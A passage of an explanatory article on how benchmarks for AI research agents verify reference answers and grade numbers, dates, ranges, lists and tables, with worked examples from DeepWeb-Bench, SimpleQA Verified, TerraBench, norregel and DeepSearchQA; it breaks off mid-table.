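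Some historical questions have no single correct answer. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) uses 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, some of which require an essay, and grades the responses on nine dimensions. This avoids treating one defensible answer as the only correct one, but it is harder than checking a number or date.

### Grading the sources

When sources disagree, a benchmark's makers can rank them by how close each is to whoever produced the fact. DeepWeb-Bench, for example, uses four grades of source. For US payrolls, the Bureau of Labor Statistics release would come first, then an archive like ALFRED, then a site that republishes official data, and finally a news story.

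The source ranking helps because copies go out of date. The 89% measles figure for Estonia on Knoema was once official, but WHO and UNICEF have since changed it to 85%. However, the ranking can't determine which version of a figure to use when every version comes from the same source, as with the four BLS figures for June 2025.

### Computing the answer from saved files

Saving a copy of the data fixes the version used to establish the correct answers. On August 31, 2026, Necula saved the Eurostat data for a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and used a program to calculate the reference answers from the saved files. The 30 requests covered seven datasets, on subjects such as population, unemployment, prices, energy and businesses' use of AI. Each request had a tolerance suited to its unit.

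The model's programs fetched their data from Eurostat's live service on September 2, so a correct program could have failed if Eurostat had revised a figure after the reference copy was saved. Necula compared the live data with the saved copy for each of the 30 requests, and they all matched.

The model attempted every request three times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs. A program counted as exactly right if it ran, produced valid output, used the right dataset and filters, returned the right kind of result in the right unit, and got the values within tolerance. A silent error is a program that ran normally but gave a wrong answer.

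| What the model received | Programs that ran | Exactly right | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 46 of 71 |
| A card explaining the dataset | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 (51.1%) | 23 of 69 |
| The card, and up to two more tries with error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 21 of 90 |
| The card, and up to two more tries without error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 18 of 87 |

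The error messages made no measurable difference. With them, the model retried 20 runs and got 14 exactly right, compared with 10 of 15 without them. But 30 requests are too few to rule out an effect of about 12 points in either direction. The messages also covered only technical failures, so they couldn't have helped the model notice that it had chosen the wrong statistic.

Much of the benefit of retrying may have come from correcting failures caused by the harness. In the condition with a card and a single try, a safety check rejected 15 of the 90 programs for importing a standard Python module. These programs counted as failures even if their statistics were right. After retries with error messages, most of the remaining mistakes were results in the wrong form (nine) or the wrong unit (six).

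The model's accuracy also depended on the type of request. With the card and error messages, it got 19 of 21 direct lookups right but only 37 of 51 requests that required a calculation or a ranking. The same model would have scored higher on a benchmark with a larger share of lookups.

This method makes an answer reproducible, which is a big advantage over copying a number from a web page, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. If the program filters for the total population when the question is about the labor force, it will return the same wrong number every time.

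### Solving the question again

A second person or agent can catch such a mistake by working out the answer independently. Paul and colleagues required two people to reach the same answer, and DeepSearchQA has a three-phase verification process. VADE, the automated system from November 2026 that Chen and colleagues used to write finance questions, has unusually detailed rules for this step.

The agent that re-solves a problem from the quoted evidence gets a neutral description of each value to find. If the evidence allows more than one answer, the agent must report a gap instead of picking one. The agent that compares the two analyses may not widen a tolerance to make two values agree. The system tries to repair a disagreement at most twice before dropping the candidate.

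This comparison exposed a defect in 5.9% of the finance candidates. Chen and colleagues ran the same system in law, where the comparison exposed a defect in 16.2% of candidates. It can miss defects because the original analysis and the re-solving use the same selected quotations. In one case, two agents agreed on an answer, but the full sources supported a better one.

Once the system has written the question, a reviewer is given only the question, the cut-off date and the permitted tools, as a solver would be. The reviewer searches public sources and considers whether another reasonable definition or version of the data would change the answer. For a question about June's jobs, the reviewer should find the four vintages at this step. In this blind review, reviewers sent back 22% of the finance questions and 7% of the law questions at the first attempt.

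A second reviewer then sees everything, recalculates the important numbers and checks that the marking scheme matches the question. This reviewer sent back more questions, 47% in finance and 38% in law. Another agent must confirm each objection before the system makes a repair, and the system discards any question that still fails after five repairs.

Re-solving takes a lot of work, so Chen and colleagues tested whether inspection could replace it, using 133 defects that re-solving had already found. An agent inspected the faulty analyses and the evidence, then a second inspector reviewed its report. Together the inspectors identified 57% of the defects, partly identified 11% and missed 32%. They did worst when the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another answer.

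The test was somewhat unfair to the inspectors because it included only defects that re-solving could find, and an inspector might catch others. But the result is still a good reason to hide the answer from at least one checker, because seeing a plausible explanation makes it harder to think of an alternative.

### Wrong reference answers and the highest possible score

Some errors survive all of this. Chen and colleagues measured how many in several ways.

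| Questions | Who checked them | Questions with a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 186 finance questions from VADE | Two people with finance backgrounds | 12 (6.5%) |
| 50 law questions from VADE | One person with a legal background | 1 (2%) |
| 50 finance questions from VADE | Automated review and re-solving | 4 (8%) |
| 50 finance questions that a model wrote in one pass | Automated review and re-solving | 16 (32%) |

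These rates are rough. With 4 flawed questions out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. The rows also count different things. Nine of the 12 flaws that the finance reviewers confirmed were marking schemes that required more than the question did, and only one was a misstatement or omission in the reference analysis. The automated checks looked only for defects in the answer itself. They also favored VADE, because its questions had already passed similar checks. Still, the gap between 32% and 8% is large enough to suggest that nobody should trust reference answers that a model writes in one pass.

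Human reviewers also miss problems. One of the two finance reviewers flagged 14 questions and the other flagged only five, four of which the first had also flagged. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 50 of the same questions and found all five problems that people had confirmed in them. Claude Fable 5.2 also raised nine false alarms and GPT-6 Astra raised seven, so the models are useful for a first pass if an expert checks what they flag.

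Wrong reference answers limit even a perfect agent's score. If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, and an agent never gives the same wrong answer, its score is its true accuracy multiplied by (1 − *e*). With 6.5% of reference answers wrong, a perfect agent scores 93.5%. The real limit for VADE is probably a little higher, because an agent may happen to include the extra detail that an unfair marking scheme requires.

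Small error rates add up when a question has many parts. VADE's marking schemes contain about 12 required values on average, and an agent must get all of them right. If each value had a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, about 6% of the marking schemes would contain at least one wrong value.

Errors in the reference answers matter most when agents are accurate. If two agents have true accuracies of 95% and 98%, the second makes 60% fewer mistakes. But if 6.5% of the reference answers are wrong, the agents score 88.8% and 91.6%, and the second appears to make only 25% fewer. More than three-quarters of its apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong.

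An agent can also get credit for a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the benchmark's makers. If a reference answer comes from an outdated table, an agent that copies the table passes, while one that finds the revised figure fails. This is a particular risk when the model being tested, or a closely related one, also wrote the reference answers.

Makers of a benchmark can find many of the errors in its reference answers by rechecking questions that the best agents all fail, especially if the agents agree on a different answer. But they should also recheck a random sample of the questions that agents pass. If they recheck only the failures, their corrections can raise scores but never lower them, and wrong reference answers that agents happened to match will remain.

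## Grading a number or date when a range of values is right

A benchmark's makers have to decide how far an answer can be from the reference answer and still count as correct. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282. A model answered 8,333, which is 0.6% too high, and the grader marked it wrong.

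SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, so it tests whether models can answer from memory. Models with search tools get nearly every question right. But a grader compares two numbers the same way whether or not the model looked anything up, so Haas and colleagues' fix to their grader also works for web research.

### Why several answers can be right

Sometimes a quantity has one true value, but sources round it. If a report lists 8,282 volunteers and a press release gives 8,300, an agent that relies on the press release hasn't really made a mistake. A small tolerance is enough in such cases, because a number rounded to the nearest hundred is off by at most 50.

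Other questions have several exact answers that a careful researcher could defend. If a question asks how many jobs the US gained in June 2025 and doesn't name a release, the answer could be 147,000, 14,000, −13,000 or −20,000. Benchmark makers should list these values instead of accepting everything between them, since a range from −20,000 to 147,000 would include 75,000, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published for that month.

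Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, grade with such a list. An answer *x* is correct if it is within 5% of any accepted value *e*:

|*x* − *e*| / |*e*| ≤ 0.05 for at least one *e*

The formula doesn't work when the accepted value is zero, so in that case the answer has to be between −0.05 and 0.05. The result can then depend on the unit, since 0.04 kilometers would pass and 40 meters would fail unless the grader converts both to the same unit first.

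A list of accepted values can also prevent a problem that Nusrat (2026) found in *MedPhysBench* after testing 12 models on the calculations of hospital physicists. Some questions ask how thick a wall must be to shield people from a radiotherapy machine. The professional guidance sets one factor to 1 in its formula but to 1/4 in some worked examples, and using 1/4 makes the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. The questions didn't say which value to use, and the grader accepted only answers within 1% of the result for a factor of 1. It therefore rejected nine answers, from six models, that followed the worked examples. Accepting both values, each with a 1% tolerance, would have added only those nine answers, while a single tolerance of 28% would also have let in a lot of real mistakes. Nusrat plans to state the factor in the next version of the questions, which is better than accepting both values.

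Finally, some quantities can only be estimated. In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask what share of the Chinese carmaker BYD's operating profit is exposed to EU tariffs. They multiply about 45,000 cars by an average price of 250,000 yuan and a tariff of 17%, then divide by a profit of about 26 billion yuan. The result is just over 7%, and their reference range is 6% to 9%. An analyst who assumes a slightly different average price will get a different figure without making a mistake.

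### Grading rules from strict to lenient

The strictest rule is exact match, which requires the answer *x* to equal the reference answer *y*. It is the right rule for small counts. For example, the EU has 27 member states, so an answer of 26 is wrong even though it is off by less than 4%.

SimpleQA's original grader required an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If that figure stands for units of size *u*, the rule is:

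|*x* − *y*| ≤ *u* / 2

For 8,282, *u* is 1, so 8,282 is the only whole number that passes. If the makers had written 8,300 instead, *u* would be 100 and every answer from 8,250 to 8,350 would pass, including 8,333. The rule's strictness therefore depends on how the makers happened to round the answer. The rule is also ambiguous, because 8,300 could be a rounded figure or an exact count that ends in two zeros.

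Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a lowest and highest acceptable value for each question, *L* ≤ *x* ≤ *U*, which they write into the reference answer. For the volunteers, the range is 8,199 to 8,365. A model judge still reads the response, but it no longer has to decide what is close enough. The width depends on the kind of number:

| Kind of number | Accepted error | Share of numerical answers |
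|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and values that are exact by nature | none | 44% |
| Medium-sized quantities, usually 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 42% |
| Large quantities, usually above 10,000 | about 5% | 6% |

The other 8% were identifiers, codes or errors in the data, for which a range makes no sense.

The new ranges raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. That is roughly 20 more correct answers. (The score is an F1, but here it combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share of attempted questions that it got right.)

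One drawback of the categories is that the tolerance jumps at 10,000. A reference answer of 9,900 allows an error of about 99, while 10,100 allows about 505. The 5% band also looks too generous for some questions. For a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the range accepts any answer within about 105,000 of the reference figure of 2,111,578, even though the response that prompted the change was off by only 46.

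Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, which tests agents on weather and satellite data, set the tolerance *t* for each value by taking the largest of three numbers:

*t* = max(*a*, *r* × |*y*|, *f*)

Here *a* is an absolute tolerance, *r* is a relative tolerance and *f* is a floor. The relative term alone would be too strict for values near zero. For example, 1% of 0.2 millimeters of rain is 0.002 millimeters, far less than an ordinary rain gauge can measure. Since *a* and *f* are both fixed amounts, only the larger one can matter, so a simpler benchmark could use just one of them.

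An answer within *t* scores 1. Beyond that, the score halves for each further *t* of error:

score = 2^−(|*x* − *y*| / *t* − 1)

An error of twice the tolerance scores 1/2, and an error of three times the tolerance scores 1/4. Because the score falls gradually beyond the edge of the range instead of all at once, it matters less if the benchmark's makers chose a slightly wrong width.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a strict score that gives no credit beyond the tolerance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models they tested, scored 28.4 with partial credit and 22.9 without it. GPT-5.5 scored 26.5 and 21.0. The top seven models ranked in the same order on both scores. Publishing both is sensible because a partial-credit score is hard to interpret on its own. An agent that misses every value by twice the tolerance scores 50%, and so does one that gets half the values exactly right and the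 rest too far off to earn any credit.

The most lenient rules give credit for being near the right order of magnitude. AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks from 2024, uses the ratio of the larger number to the smaller:

score = max(0, 1 − log(larger / smaller))

The score reaches zero when an answer is too large or too small by a factor of about 2.7 if the formula uses natural logarithms, or ten if it uses base-10 logarithms.

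A similar rule exists for Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, a 2021 paper that introduced a set of these problems, takes off a third of a point for every factor of ten:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(*x* / *y*)| / 3)

Neither formula can handle zero or negative numbers without a special rule, so they are no use for monthly changes in jobs.

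The table applies all six rules to the same answers. The reference answer is 8,282, and TerraBench's rule uses a tolerance of 1%, or 82.82. The AssistantBench column uses natural logarithms.

| Answer | Exact match | Last significant figure | Range 8,199–8,365 | TerraBench | AssistantBench | Fermi problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 8,333 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
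| 8,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| 82,820 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.667 |

An agent that gave the first four answers would score 0% under the strictest rules, 50% under the range rule, 73% under TerraBench's rule and over 98% under the last two. The answer in the bottom row has a misplaced decimal point, yet it still gets two-thirds of the credit under the Fermi rule. Order-of-magnitude credit should be reserved for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city, because it is far too lenient for published statistics.

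### How wide the range should be

A tolerance should be wide enough to accept legitimate differences but narrow enough to reject the mistakes the question is meant to catch. Legitimate differences in a published number come mostly from rounding, but when a number is derived, small errors in the inputs can become much larger in the result.

Subtraction is the worst case. Suppose two true values are 105 and 100, and an agent's sources are each off by up to 1%. The difference should be 5. If the first figure is 1.05 too high and the second is 1.00 too low, the agent gets 7.05, which is 41% too much. In general, if both figures *A* and *B* are positive and can be off by a share *ε*, the largest relative error in their difference is:

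*ε* × (*A* + *B*) / |*A* − *B*|

Adding or dividing the two figures is safer than subtracting them. The sum is off by at most 1%, and the ratio by about 2%. But a growth rate is a ratio minus 1, so its percentage error can be much larger, as with a difference. Growth of 5% could come out as anything from 2.9% to 7.1%.

A single percentage is a bad tolerance for a whole benchmark. The US job totals for May and June 2025 were both about 158.5 million, and the fall between them was 20,000. If each total were off by 0.1%, the fall could be off by 317,000, almost 16 times its size. The grader should use an absolute tolerance for the change.

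A grader can treat rounded inputs the same way. In the earlier US unemployment example, the published 4.5% could be anything from 4.45% to 4.55% and the 4.3% anything from 4.25% to 4.35%, so the true fall was between 0.1 and 0.3 points. If the question doesn't say when to round, the grader should accept both 0.2 and 0.3.

Nusrat turned this reasoning into a procedure for MedPhysBench. A program generates the questions, so it can also change the inputs and recalculate the answers. For each type and difficulty of question, Nusrat:

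1. took 300 questions and changed each decimal input at random by up to 0.05%
2. did this 20 times per question and recorded the largest change in the answer
3. found the level that 99% of the questions stayed within, and added the rounding of the final answer
4. chose the narrowest tolerance that covered the total from 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%

Most question types ended up with a tolerance of 1%. Nusrat widened the tolerance for one type to 2% by hand because solvers also had to calculate and round some intermediate distances, which the procedure didn't include. For a web benchmark, the natural amount to change each input by is half a unit in its last published digit.

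Benchmark designers also need to find out which mistakes the tolerance hides. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction, and calculated the wrong answers they would produce. Counting each mistake separately at each difficulty level gave 180 cases. In 146 of them, the mistake typically shifted the answer by at least twice the tolerance, and the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. In 26 cases, the typical shift was smaller than the tolerance, and the grader rejected at most 48%. It rejected none of the answers that left out either of two small corrections in the hardest beam calibration questions.

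A tolerance can also be too wide compared with the spread of plausible answers. On those same calibration questions, giving the same well-chosen number every time passed 29% of them. This could easily happen with web questions too. If questions about rich countries' unemployment rates accept errors of one percentage point, an agent that always answers 4.5% will often pass. Benchmark makers can check for this by grading a constant guess.

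When a question has no formula to perturb, experts have to choose the tolerance. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, had agents write software to analyze the behavior of fruit flies. The researchers set each tolerance with scientists in the field, who considered how much valid solutions vary and how much an error would disturb later steps. They then regraded the same work twice, once with every tolerance halved and once with every tolerance doubled. Of 96 trials, 88% kept their result at half the tolerance and 92% at double.

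These averages are reassuring, but the changes were concentrated in a few tasks. In one task, agents had to calculate features such as speed from the flies' tracks. They passed 10 of 12 trials at the normal tolerance and none when it was halved. In another, they had to work out when each leg was on the ground, and doubling the tolerance raised passes from 2 to 8 out of 12. In those two tasks, whether agents appeared able to do the work depended largely on the tolerance.

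Ran and colleagues did a similar test on 670 questions from another benchmark. Raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% increased the scores of six models by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so most of the wrong answers were off by more than 20%, and 5% was a safe choice. A benchmark's makers can run this check with little effort, because they only need to regrade saved answers.

Even a wide range doesn't help if it is in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues give BYD's gross profit per car as 38,200 yuan and accept answers from 35,000 to 42,000. They say the figure comes from revenue of 602 billion yuan in the car business, a gross margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million cars. Those numbers actually give about 28,500, which would be marked wrong. They also describe a model that mistakenly used the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan and got a result 34% too low. By their own figures, that mistake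 gives about 36,800, which would be marked correct.

### When the answer is itself a range

Agents often reply with "between 40 and 50" or "around 45", especially when sources disagree. Nusrat's grader fails any answer that is a range or a list of alternatives. Haas and colleagues allow a model to mention several candidates if it gives one as its final answer; otherwise, they count the question as not attempted.

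Their guidelines treat vague numbers the same way. If the acceptable range is 118,000 to 122,000, they grade "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. Since part of the score counts only attempted questions, a model can reduce the penalty for a wrong number by adding "around".

In DeepWeb-Bench, agents should answer with a range when the quantity can only be estimated. Under the rule in the paper's appendix, an answer gets full credit if it covers at least 80% of the reference range and the agent explains its method. An overlap of 30% to 80% gets half credit. A single number is "treated as a range of width zero".

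The rule compares the overlap only with the width of the reference range, so a very wide answer can score higher than a precise one. If the reference is 40 to 50, an answer of 0 to 1,000 gets full credit because it covers the whole range, while an answer of 45 gets no credit because a single number has no width. GPT-5.5 does the grading and may well apply the rule more sensibly than the wording suggests. When Xie and colleagues compared its grades with those of two people on 200 answers, most of the disagreements were about ranges.

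The tariff question's version of the rule accepts answers within 2 percentage points of the central estimate of about 7%, or roughly 5% to 9%. The reference range starts at 6%, so an answer of 5.5% is within the tolerance but outside the reference range.

The appendix's rule for precise answers has a similar gap. An answer gets half credit if it has the right sign and direction but is outside the tolerance. That makes sense when a question asks about a change, because knowing that profits rose is useful. But when a question asks for a total, such as the number of volunteers, even an answer of one billion would get half credit.

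One remedy for the wide range is intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the answer and the reference range by everything that either covers. The answer of 0 to 1,000 scores 10/1,000, or 0.01. But 45 still scores zero, because a single number has no width. An agent gets a high score by closely reproducing the reference range, but it can be right about the quantity without doing so.

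The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described a better measure in 2007, called the interval score. The agent gives a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. The score is a penalty, so lower is better:

penalty = (*u* − *l*) + (2 / *α*) × (distance from the true value to the nearest limit, if it falls outside)

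For a 90% range, *α* is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20, so each unit by which the range misses the correct value adds 20 times as much to the penalty as each unit of width.

This makes it best for an agent to report what it believes. Raising the upper limit by one unit always worsens the score by 1, but improves it by 20 if the true value is higher still, so it is worth doing when the chance of a higher value is more than 5%. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the agent does best when it leaves a 5% chance that the true value is above the range and a 5% chance that it is below.

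The next table compares the three measures for a reference range of 40 to 50, assuming the agent always explains its method. Calculating the interval score requires a true value, which a reference range doesn't supply, so the fourth column uses 45 and the last column shows the average penalty over all true values from 40 to 50.

| Answer | DeepWeb-Bench's printed rule | Intersection over union | Interval penalty if the truth is 45 | Average interval penalty |
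|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 42 to 48 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 6 | 14 |
| 45 to 55 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 10 | 35 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the interval score ranks an answer of 45 above an answer of 0 to 1,000. It also gives 45 a perfect score if that is the exact value, but penalizes it as overconfident if the truth could be anywhere from 40 to 50. Its main inconvenience is that the penalty is in the units of the question, so a benchmark can't average penalties in yuan and percentages without first dividing each one by something, such as the size of the reference answer.

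For most web research questions, it is simpler to ask for a single best estimate and check whether it falls inside the acceptable range. The interval score is worth the added complexity when the benchmark is meant to test whether agents estimate their own uncertainty accurately.

### Dates

The same ideas apply to dates, except that the tolerance has to be a number of days or years rather than a percentage, because the year 0 is an arbitrary starting point. One percent of 1914 is about 19 years, so a 1% tolerance would accept 1900 as the year the First World War started.

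The length of a period is an ordinary quantity, so a grader can apply a relative tolerance, but answers usually disagree because some count the first day and others don't. Haas and colleagues include a question about how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India. The reference answer is 1 year and 161 days, but a model that gave the correct start and end dates answered 1 year and 162 days. The accepted range is now 1 year and 160 to 162 days.

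When two calendars or conventions give different dates, the grader needs a list of accepted dates instead of a range, as with the job figures. A range between George Washington's Old Style and modern birth dates would accept more than a year of wrong dates. The Old Style date should probably count only if the agent labels it, since a reader would otherwise take it for a modern date and get the year wrong.

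Partial dates are easiest to grade as sets of days, so that "June 1788" means all 30 days of that month. The grader first reduces the reference answer to the precision that the question asks for. An answer is correct if all its days fall within the reference answer, too vague if it includes the reference answer and other days as well, and wrong if the two have no days in common. For example, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the US Constitution on June 21, 1788:

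| Answer | Question asks for the day | Question asks for the month | Question asks for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 1788 | correct | correct | correct |
| June 1788 | too vague | correct | correct |
| 1788 | too vague | too vague | correct |
| July 2, 1788 | wrong | wrong | correct |

Haas and colleagues found that some of SimpleQA's reference dates were more precise than the question required, and others less precise. They corrected these dates against the sources. As the last row of the table shows, if the question asks only for the year but the reference answer includes June 21, a grader could reject July 2 for contradicting it.

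For an approximate date such as Chaucer's birth, a benchmark's makers might accept any year from 1338 to 1345. "The 1340s" overlaps with this range but extends past it, so the makers have to decide in advance how to grade such an answer. They shouldn't reward an answer just for covering the accepted range, as DeepWeb-Bench's printed rule does, because "the 14th century" would then get full marks.

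If the answer is a period with known start and end dates, such as a term of office, the grader should check each date separately. If an agent answers 1914 to 1919 for the First World War, intersection over union gives it a score of 5/6, counting whole years, but doesn't show that only the end date is wrong. For a period that hasn't ended, the grader needs to use the question's cut-off date as the end date.

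### A separate verdict for outdated answers

The October 2026 benchmark *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) distinguishes outdated figures from figures that were never published. Its 916 questions ask for numbers in Norwegian law as of a stated date, such as a tax rate or an age limit. Each question comes with the history of the value, so a program can compare an answer with every earlier version.

The program gives one of four verdicts. An answer is correct if it equals the value in force on that date, outdated if it equals an earlier value, and wrong if it is any other number, including a later value. It is uninterpretable if the program can't find exactly one number on the answer line.

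Claude Opus 5.5, answering from memory, got 46.7% of the 880 questions in the main analysis right. Another 6.5% of its answers were outdated, typically by a year, and 46.4% were wrong. Most of the wrong answers didn't match any past value, so old training data was not the main cause of the model's errors. An outdated answer from an agent with a search tool would be more informative, because it would suggest that the agent had found the right series but missed the latest release.

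Format can greatly affect a model's score. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, 94.0% were uninterpretable and only 0.5% were right. Nicolaysen counts uninterpretable answers against the model, so its score is a poor measure of how much Norwegian law it knows.

One weakness of the outdated verdict is that values sometimes return to an earlier level or stay the same for years. In 234 of the 880 questions, the correct value equals an earlier one, so the program can't distinguish an answer based on the current rule from one based on an old rule.

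The other weakness is that a wrong guess can match an old value by chance, and a long history makes this more likely. Nicolaysen tested whether models give more outdated answers about values that took effect after their training data ended. Across five models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for these values. But these values also had more earlier versions that a guess could match. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the gap fell to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7, so there may be no effect.

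The history itself must be correct, and partial dates can introduce errors. Some Norwegian tax provisions take effect from an income year rather than a specific day. Nicolaysen's program failed to detect this wording and gave ten questions the wrong starting date. Nicolaysen excluded the five that also had the wrong reference answer.

The four verdicts would work well for statistics that agencies revise. For a question about the latest estimate of the change in US jobs in June 2025, −20,000 is correct, while 147,000, 14,000 and −13,000 are outdated. An agent that mixes releases gets 941,000, which is wrong.

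Unlike norregel, which compares exact values, a grader that allows a tolerance can accept outdated answers. A relative tolerance of 5% around Estonia's revised measles figure of 85% accepts anything from 80.75% to 89.25%, so the old figure of 89% would count as correct. The tolerance has to be smaller than the revision to exclude outdated answers.

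## Grading lists, tables and cited sources

A grader handling a list or table needs a tolerance for each number and a way to score an answer that leaves out items or includes wrong ones. Some graders also check whether the pages an agent cites support its answer.

### How DeepSearchQA scores a list

Google released DeepSearchQA in December 2025. Its 900 questions cover 17 fields, and many specify whose statistics to use. One asks which Canadian provinces and territories had more than 30 small population centers, a growing economy and more than 50,000 people with an Aboriginal identity in 2016, all according to Statistics Canada. Others name Eurostat or the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Gupta and colleagues made every question either specify a date or rely on a source that doesn't change, so that the reference answers would stay correct for longer.

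The team checked the reference answers in three phases. First, three reviewers tried to answer each question without seeing the reference answer. Second, the team compared the results. Third, when results differed, the team decided whether the reference answer needed correcting, a reviewer had made a mistake, or the question was ambiguous. It dropped the ambiguous questions.

The scores use three standard measures:

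- precision = correct items listed / all items listed
- recall = correct items listed / items in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × correct items listed / (all items listed + items in the reference answer)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a high score by listing everything it finds. Gupta and colleagues calculate F1 for each question and then average the scores.

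They also give each answer one of four verdicts. An answer is fully correct if it matches the reference list exactly, and correct with extraneous answers if it has everything on the list plus at least one wrong item. It is partially correct if it has only some of the right items, and fully incorrect if it has none. If a question has a single answer, the response is either right or wrong. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra or Sydney" is wrong, even though the F1 formula would give it 0.67.

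### How one revised figure changes a list

When a question has a threshold, a small change in one number can add or remove an item from the correct list. In the vaccination question, Estonia's revised measles coverage is exactly the minimum of 85%. If WHO and UNICEF had accepted Estonia's own figure of 84%, the correct list would have been only Bahrain and Latvia. An agent using the old figure of 89% would then have wrongly included Estonia, scoring a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8.

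The penalty is smaller for longer lists. Suppose a list had five countries, A to E, until a revision removed E:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | fully correct |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | correct with extraneous answers |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | partially correct |
| A, B, C, E | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | partially correct |
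| E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | fully incorrect |

The agent in the second row may have made only one mistake, using the older figure. It gets most of the credit under F1 but isn't fully correct. If the revision had added a fifth country instead, an agent that missed it would also have an F1 of 0.89, but its answer would count as partially correct. With 50 countries on the reference list, one extra country would lower F1 only to 0.99.

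### The first results

Kaggle, Google's data science platform, ran the first evaluation. These four systems had the highest shares of fully correct answers, though newer systems have since replaced all of them. The partially correct column is 100% minus the shares for the other three verdicts.

| System | Fully correct (%) | Extraneous answers (%) | Partially correct (%) | Fully incorrect (%) | F1 |
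|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09 | 10.30 | 13.66 | 9.95 | 81.90 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18 | 8.12 | 12.57 | 14.13 | 78.98 |
| GPT-5 | 59.41 | 6.56 | 14.12 | 19.91 | 73.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.56 | 9.89 | 20.77 | 12.78 | 76.86 |

The best agent's F1 is almost 16 points higher than its share of fully correct answers because F1 gives partial credit. About 24% of its answers were partly correct, and their average F1 works out at 0.66. The average is almost the same for the other three systems.

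The choice of measure can change the ranking. GPT-5 got more answers fully correct than Gemini 3 Pro, but its F1 was lower because it also got more answers completely wrong. F1 is the better guide for someone who will check the list and add to it. The share of fully correct answers matters more to someone who wants to count the items or calculate an average from them.

Gupta and colleagues also had the Gemini agent try each question several times. The share of fully correct answers rose from 67.18% with one attempt to 74.51% with two, 81.72% with four and 85.71% with eight. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the attempts were combined. A majority vote can't explain the increase, because there is no majority when two attempts disagree, and choosing between them at random would keep the score at about 67%.

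A question most likely counted as solved if any attempt was right. In that case, users could get the improvement only if they already knew which answer was correct. This scoring would also mean that the agent tends to fail the same questions every time, since two independent attempts would have solved about 89% of the questions. If a model chose or merged the answers instead, users could get the improvement without knowing the correct answer.

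Kaggle also hosts the official leaderboard. Other sites collect newer results, but their figures are hard to compare. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 and Kimi K2.6 in fourth place at 0.830. A score of 0.931 would be a much stronger result if it measured the share of fully correct answers rather than F1. Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80, about twice its F1 of 40.20 in Google's table, probably because the model ran in a different harness. The same page lists GPT-5 at 79, which appears to be the F1 of GPT-5 Pro.

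### Tables

Tables complicate grading further because an agent can find the right items but get some facts about them wrong. One question in *WideSearch*, a 2025 benchmark from ByteDance, asks for every Taylor Swift tour concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells.

The grader first checks that the answer is a valid table with the right columns, and gives it a zero if it isn't. Next, it matches the rows to the reference table using a key, which is one or more columns that identify each row. For the concerts, the key is the date. The grader then compares the cells in each pair of matched rows. Each column has its own rule, such as an exact match for countries, a tolerance for numbers or a model judge for venue names.

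*WideSearch* reports the share of tables that are completely right and F1 scores for rows and for cells. A row counts as right only if all its cells are. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a later benchmark, adds an F1 score for the key columns alone, which shows whether the agent found the right items.

Suppose the reference table has ten concerts and five columns, so 50 cells. If the cells in unmatched rows count as wrong, four mistakes would have these effects:

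| Mistake | Key F1 | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Table completely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
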